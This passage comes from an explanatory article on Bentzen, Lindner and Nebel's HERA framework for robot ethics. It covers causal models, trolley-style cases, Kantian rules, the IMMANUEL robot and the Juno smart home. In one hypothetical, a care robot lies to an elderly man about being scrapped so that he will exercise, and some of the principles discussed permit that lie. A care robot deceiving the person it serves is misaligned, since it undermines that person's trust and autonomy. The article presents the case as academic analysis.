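Warwick had also suggested growing a culture of more than 100 billion human neurons and using it to study diseases such as Alzheimer's. Bentzen answered that if this brain were superior to ours, it should have at least the same rights as we do, so nobody could give it a disease for research. Someone who judges actions only by their results might accept the experiment for the sake of a cure, but would also have to count the value of the superior brain.

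His sharpest words were about a household robot with neurons from a dying relative, which Warwick thought might bring back happy memories. Bentzen compared this to making lampshades from human skin, as in Nazi Germany. The comparison conveys his horror at treating human remains as household equipment, but it overlooks that a dying person could consent, as organ donors do, while the Nazis' victims had no choice.

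### What he said in public

A month after that paper came out, on 25 April 2016, Bentzen spoke about self-driving cars at a public event in Denmark hosted by the newspaper *Information*. According to DataEthics' *Ethical Challenges in Self-Driving Cars*, he suggested Pareto optimization as one way to build an ethical robot, and described it as making the situation better for as many people as possible. If the report is accurate, he left out the condition that no one be made worse off, and an audience could easily have taken him for a utilitarian.

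He also asked whether the producers, the politicians or the users should decide how the cars behave. He thought producers should not decide alone, and that users might switch their car to "egoist mode". The worry about users was reasonable. Fink and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Bonnefon and others, in which participants wanted other people to buy cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good, but preferred to ride in cars that protected passengers first.

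When DataEthics asked about the data that such cars collect, Bentzen said this was a separate debate from the one about the technology. Malene Freudendal Petersen of Roskilde University disagreed because she thought data was perhaps the most important issue for earning people's trust. A site manager from Volvo sided with Bentzen, saying the cars could in principle drive without collecting personal data, but he added that Volvo wanted the data anyway.

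In DTU's *When will we see self-driving cars on the roads in Denmark* (2026), Otto Anker Nielsen, a professor of transport modelling, says Denmark is well behind Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands, which are testing self-driving lorries. Oslo, London, Hamburg and Zurich are trying out robot taxis.

The questions and results of the vehicle polls on Bentzen's website are not on record. Polls could have shown him which principles people would accept in a car, but not which principles are justified, and he asked for justification in his abstract.

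Equally little information is available about Bentzen's Danish article, *Vi lægger livet i robotters hænder*. DTU's database classifies it as "communication" rather than research, and it is unknown how he answered the question in its title.

He opened his 2017 talk with two passages by Stuart Russell from that year's *Global Risks Report*. In one, Russell wrote that few people in the field believe in built-in limits to machine intelligence, and that it is prudent to prepare for machines that exceed human abilities. In the other, which includes the line about cooking the cat, Russell expected household robots and digital assistants to give developers a reason to work on value alignment, or getting machines to learn what people want. These are Russell's forecasts, and the rest of Bentzen's slides are about small models with a handful of actions and consequences. No statement by Bentzen himself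 about advanced AI has been found, but he may well have made one, since so few of his public remarks survive.

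## What did he build with Felix Lindner and Bernhard Nebel?

Bentzen brought to HERA his 2016 method for turning the principle of double effect into a formula. Felix Lindner brought experience with robots. He studied computer science in Hamburg, wrote a dissertation there on how robots should navigate among people, and became a lecturer at Freiburg in 2015, according to the slides of a Freiburg course, *Social Robotics* (Lindner, Wächter and Nebel, 2019). Bernhard Nebel headed the artificial intelligence lab where Lindner worked.

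The papers don't list each person's contribution, but the order and names of the authors give some idea. Bentzen wrote the 2016 paper alone. Lindner is first author and Bentzen a co-author of three papers: the 2017 overview, a study of conversations about lying, and the paper on Kant. Of these papers, Nebel co-wrote only the overview. Lindner published further work in 2019 without Bentzen. Bentzen probably contributed more of the logic and philosophy, and Lindner more of the software and the robot.

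### Describing a situation to a robot

HERA judges an action by checking a formula against a description of the situation. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017), this description is called a causal agency model. It has six parts:

- *A*, the possible actions, including refraining.
- *C*, the consequences, each of which either happens or doesn't.
- *F*, a rule for each consequence that determines whether it happens, given the actions and the other consequences.
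- *I*, what the agent intends by each action. This always includes the action itself, and anything else on the list must be something the action influences.
- *u*, a whole number for each action and consequence, positive if it is good and negative if it is bad.
- *W*, the options open to the agent, each of which consists of exactly one action.

Some principles also depend on what caused what, so HERA uses a but-for test. In a given situation, *y* is a but-for cause of *z* if both are true and *z* would be false if *y* were switched to false. The switch overrides whatever rule normally determines *y* and leaves the other rules unchanged. An action's "direct consequences" are the consequences it is a but-for cause of, however many steps lie in between.

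Refraining doesn't appear in any of the rules, so in HERA it never causes anything. Many philosophers would dispute this. A user who disagrees has to change the model, because choosing another principle won't help.

### Why more than one principle?

Most earlier systems either labelled certain actions as wrong or maximized total utility. Lindner and colleagues gave three reasons for equipping a robot with several ethical principles. An action that several principles permit may be acceptable to more people. If the principles conflict, the robot can signal uncertainty, hesitate and ask a human. Giving robots different principles can also give them different personalities.

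Asking a human is the most useful of these ideas, since it gives the robot something sensible to do when moral theory doesn't settle the question. Some evidence suggests that it would ask at the right moments. The paper cites a psychological study, with Lindner and Bentzen among its authors, in which the utilitarian and Pareto principles disagreed in exactly the cases that people rated as morally difficult. The argument from wider acceptance is weaker, because passing three principles that a programmer installed is little evidence of how many people would approve.

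### A trolley, a boat and a lie

The paper works through three cases.

A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander throws a switch to send it down a sidetrack, where it will kill one. Each death counts as −1 and each survival as +1, so throwing the switch scores −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining scores 1 − 5 = −4.

An overloaded boat will sink and drown all four people aboard unless the crew throws the biggest person into the sea. He dies either way. His death has a value of −1 and the other three deaths together have a value of −3, while survival has values of +1 and +3. Throwing him overboard scores −1 + 3 = 2, and refraining scores −1 − 3 = −4.

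A care robot wants the elderly Mr. Smith to exercise, so it falsely tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. He believes it, which motivates him to exercise, and he gets healthy. His false belief has a value of −1, being healthy +5 and being unhealthy −5, so lying scores 4 and not lying scores −5.

| Principle | Throw the switch | Refrain | Throw the man | Refrain | Lie | Refrain |
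|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permissible | Forbidden | Permissible | Forbidden | Permissible | Forbidden |
| Pareto | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | Forbidden | Permissible | Permissible |
| Double effect | Permissible | Not applicable | Permissible | Not applicable | Forbidden | Not applicable |

The looser form of the Pareto principle permits both options in the trolley case, because each option leaves someone dead who would live under the other. It forbids refraining in the boat case, because throwing the man overboard saves three people and adds no harm that refraining would have avoided.

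Double effect forbids the lie because the false belief is the means to health. Mr. Smith would not have exercised if he had not believed the robot, so by the but-for test something bad causes something good. The lie would still be forbidden if the value of his health were 500 instead of 5. Someone who thinks that lying is wrong in itself can assign the −1 to the act instead of the belief. The lie then fails the condition that the act itself be good or neutral.

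The paper is inconsistent about refraining. In its table, double effect doesn't apply to refraining, because refraining has no consequences to assess, but in its text refraining is permissible. Taken literally, the five conditions forbid refraining, since an agent who refrains intends nothing good. This matters for the care robot, which has no permissible option if double effect forbids both lying and not lying.

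### Is it acceptable to throw the man overboard?

The boat verdict is surprising, since people often use double effect to explain why one may not sacrifice a person to save others. Lindner and colleagues explain it with the but-for test. If the crew had not thrown the man, the boat would have sunk and he would have drowned anyway, so the throw was not necessary for his death and doesn't count as its cause.

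By that reasoning, nobody can cause the death of a person who is about to die. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledged this problem in their 2018 paper on Kant, using the example of someone who shoots a man already dying of poison. The shot is not a but-for cause of his death. HERA also has a "do no harm" principle, which forbids an action only if it causes something bad. In the boat case, this principle permits the crew to drown the man.

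Joseph Halpern, the computer scientist whose account of causation HERA simplifies, has a fuller definition that avoids this result. It lets some of the actual facts stay fixed during the test. If the boat stays afloat and nobody throws the man, he lives, so the throw does cause his death. The 2017 paper mentions Halpern's fuller definitions but treats them as irrelevant to its purposes.

Even with the fuller definition, double effect would permit the throw. The death is now a consequence of the act, but it still isn't a means to anything. The others live because the boat is lighter, and they would live even if the man survived in the water. The model would therefore permit the throw even if he alone would have survived the sinking, which is much harder to accept. An engineer could prevent this by giving a negative value to throwing someone into the sea. But then double effect would forbid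 the throw in the original case too, and all four people would drown.

In the case as described, the verdict is defensible. The man loses a few minutes of life, and three people live who would otherwise have died. But this depends on the sinking being certain, and the model cannot represent any doubt about it. A real crew would wonder whether a ship might pass or whether throwing out the cargo would be enough. They might also ask for a volunteer or draw lots, which are not among the model's two options.

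### A robot that is unsure what is good

Whoever builds the model sets the numbers in these cases. To let a robot learn them, Lindner and colleagues gave it several models, each with a probability. They tested this on a deliberately silly problem from Stuart Armstrong, in which a robot must either bake a cake or kill three people and doesn't know which outcome humans value.

The robot starts with four models of cakes and deaths, each with a probability of 0.25: both are bad, only cakes are good, only deaths are good, or both are good. It sees people praise or punish things and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It assumes that people praise a good thing with probability 0.8 and something that isn't good with probability 0.2. For punishment, these probabilities are reversed.

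When someone praises a cake, the two models in which cakes are good rise to 0.40 each and the others fall to 0.10. When someone then punishes a killing, the model in which only cakes are good rises to 0.64. To find out how confident it should be that an action is permissible, the robot adds up the probabilities of the models in which a given principle permits it:

| Confidence that baking / killing is permissible | At first | After praise for a cake | After punishment for a killing |
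|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.20 |
| Double effect | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.20 |
| Pareto | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.60 | 0.96 / 0.36 |

The praise gives the utilitarian robot no useful information. Three deaths count for 3 points and a cake for 1, so the best option depends only on whether deaths are good or bad. Lindner and colleagues suggested testing whether utilitarian people also find such information less helpful.

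The example also shows a flaw in the Pareto principle, which doesn't account for how bad each consequence is. If cakes and deaths are both bad, each option has a bad consequence that the other lacks, so the principle permits killing three people to avoid baking an unwelcome cake.

The method has a narrower use than the term "moral uncertainty" suggests, because the robot learns what people approve of, which isn't always what is right, and a human still has to supply the causal links and the intentions. The paper also leaves open how confident the robot should be before it acts.

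### Arguing with IMMANUEL

The team put HERA into a humanoid robot called IMMANUEL, short for "Interactive Moral Machine bAsed oN mUltiple Ethical principLes". They built it on InMoov, an open-source design with 3D-printable parts. The software takes a model and a principle and returns a verdict and the conditions the action meets or violates. The robot turns these into speech using stored sentence patterns. For example, it can say that the principle of double effect rules out a lie because lying would use a bad means. Stored movements make it look as if it is thinking.

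In another lecture of the Freiburg course, Lindner, Wächter and Nebel listed IMMANUEL as a research platform for studying human moral reasoning. It was not meant to carry out rescues.

In *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot* (2017), Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen had people talk with the robot about whether lying was permissible in a particular situation. The robot signalled that it was uncertain, disagreed with whatever view the participant held, and then asked for a justification. Participants who leaned towards utilitarian judgments were initially more certain of their view than those who leaned towards deontological ones, which rest on duties rather than results, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the conversation.

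This doesn't show that the robot's arguments were good, because being contradicted and asked for reasons can change how sure people feel, whoever does the asking. The participants' own arguments are more informative. Some people of each leaning defended lying and others argued against it, so someone's general theory was a poor guide to their view of this case. The published version of *Discussions about lying with an ethical reasoning robot* concludes that social robots need finer-grained representations of moral reasons.

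That conclusion counts against part of HERA's design, because adding a principle to the library gives a robot one more general theory, but the participants' reasons varied even among people with similar theories. The 2017 overview gave a more hopeful interpretation of the team's experiments, which suggested that talking to the robot helped some people become aware of their own moral standpoint.

### Kant for machines

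The original models contain harms and benefits but no people, so they can't show whether a person who is harmed also gains something in return. Lindner and Bentzen addressed this in 2018 by formalizing Immanuel Kant's rule that one must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end.

Their Kantian models list the moral patients (people whose treatment matters morally) and the goals of each action. They record, without numbers, whether each action or consequence affects each person positively or negatively. A person is *treated as an end* if at least one goal of the action affects them positively and none affects them negatively.

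Lindner and Bentzen offered two readings of *treated as a means*:

- Reading 1: the person is affected by the action, or by something it causes, and whatever affects them helps to bring about a goal.
- Reading 2: the person is affected by the action or any of its direct consequences, whether or not this helps to bring about a goal.

An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end. In the trolley case, Reading 1 permits the bystander to pull the lever because the death on the sidetrack does not help save the five. Reading 2 forbids it because the action affects the person on the sidetrack and none of its goals benefits that person. Lindner and Bentzen thought Reading 1 was closer to ordinary speech and Reading 2 was closer to what some people expect from Kant, and they left the choice to the user.

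The Kantian rule is sometimes more lenient than double effect. It lets Bob have his leg amputated to save his life, because he benefits from the goal, whereas double effect never allows a bad means. The Kantian rule is stricter if Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice thrilled. Everyone gains, so utilitarianism and double effect both permit the gift. The Kantian rule forbids it because Bob uses Alice's happiness to please Celia without making it one of his goals. If he also made Alice's happiness a goal, the rule would permit the gift.

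The rule captures something real about being used, but it is demanding. Lindner and Bentzen pointed out that it requires a taxi passenger to have the driver's earnings among her goals, and someone who fights off a murderer to aim to keep the murderer out of jail. For a machine, the rule may be too easy to satisfy. Bob has to care about Alice, whereas a programmer can just add a line to the robot's list of goals, and the robot may behave exactly as before.

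Kant also thought people had duties to help others, but under both readings Bob may walk past while Alice drowns, because he isn't using her. Lindner and Bentzen therefore added a principle requiring an agent to choose, among the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people.

Lindner and Bentzen could not handle another of Kant's examples, in which a man with a great talent prefers to be lazy. Both laziness and art would benefit him, so neither the rule nor the added principle favours art. Adding an audience that would enjoy his work would give the right answer for the wrong reason, because Kant considered developing one's talent a duty to oneself. They said they did not know what Kant meant by the advancement of humanity, beyond people feeling happy.

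### Who decides what affects a person?

In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) objects that this approach bases moral evaluation on an "informal and subjective notion of affect". The program applies the rule exactly, but a person has to enter who is affected and whether the effect on them is good or bad.

In Lindner and Bentzen's treatment of suicide, whoever writes the model settles the disputed moral question before the program runs. Bob wants to die to escape pain. This is impermissible in their model because death is his goal and a dead man can't benefit from anything. Someone who entered "relief from pain" as the goal, and marked it as good for Bob, would get the opposite verdict from the same rule.

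Lindner and Bentzen have no published reply on record. They could point out that they never aimed at a correct interpretation of Kant, and that they expected the theory to help people compare moral views. Stating the disputed assumption explicitly is useful for that purpose. The assumption is a bigger problem for their other aim, automatic judgments in self-driving cars and care robots, where there may be nobody to dispute it.

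Olson's alternative only partly solves the problem. It formalizes a different version of Kant's principle, which tests whether an action would still achieve its purpose if everyone with that purpose acted the same way. A false promise to repay a loan fails because nobody would believe such promises if everyone in need of money made them. This test needs no list of who is affected, but it needs a suitable description of the action. Olson concedes that a murder described as destroying a collection of cells might pass, and that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgment.

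### What became of HERA

For their 2021 paper on changing contexts, Dennis and colleagues, including Bentzen, built HERA into the smart-home software Juno. Juno updates its beliefs about the house, constructs a new HERA model from them, and uses HERA to determine which actions are permissible.

In one scenario, the home can quieten noisy children by turning on their games console. The utilitarian version does this whenever a parent wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. The Kantian version does it only for the presents, which benefit the children, because quietening them for a television programme would use them merely as a means.

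The Kantian rule can forbid actions but can't rank them, so on a quiet evening it would permit the home to evacuate the family as readily as to turn on the lights. Dennis and colleagues therefore used the utilitarian principle to choose among the actions the Kantian rule permitted. They also proved that both versions will always evacuate the house if they believe there is a fire. The proof doesn't cover a fire that the sensors miss, or the double-effect version that later ruled out evacuating because of the lights.

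Users had trouble listing the goals of each action, so Juno derives them. A consequence counts as a goal of an action if the action causes it and it is on a general list of goals for the home. This makes it harder to assign a convenient goal to a single action, though someone still writes the general list.

Lindner also worked on having HERA give reasons for its moral judgments. In *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* (2019), Lindner and Möllney distinguished sufficient reasons, necessary reasons and necessary parts of sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the verdict, and a necessary reason is a fact without which the verdict would change. Suppose a trolley will kill one person, and pulling a lever would kill a different person instead. HERA can report that "do no harm" permits not pulling the lever, and that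 a necessary reason for this verdict is that not pulling it doesn't cause the first person's death.

The explanation is accurate, but only about the model. Refraining doesn't cause the death because HERA never treats refraining as a cause. Lindner and Möllney recognised that a verdict depends on how someone models the situation as well as on the principle. In their own model, a principle that judges only the act itself permits pulling the lever, although according to many textbooks deontology forbids it. To get the textbook answer, the modeller has to give pulling the lever a negative value.

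*Perception of Creative Responses to Moral Dilemmas by a Conversational Robot* (Lindner, Kuhnert and colleagues, 2019) continued the experiments with robots that talk about dilemmas. Bentzen was not an author.

Development of the software seems to have slowed after that. Piwheels' *ethics*, a download page for HERA's Python package, lists releases from April 2017 to October 2019, including dozens in the summer and autumn of 2019. People continued to use the software. The 2024 slides for the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics* class include exercises in which students run the rescue-robot and flower examples, then program the suicide and false-promise cases themselves. Dennis and Fisher were still discussing the Juno home that year.

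No known work from 2025 or 2026 runs HERA or extends its code. Olson's 2026 paper shows that researchers still read the Kant formalization. The paper's logic doesn't use causal agency models, but Olson plans to explore them in future work.
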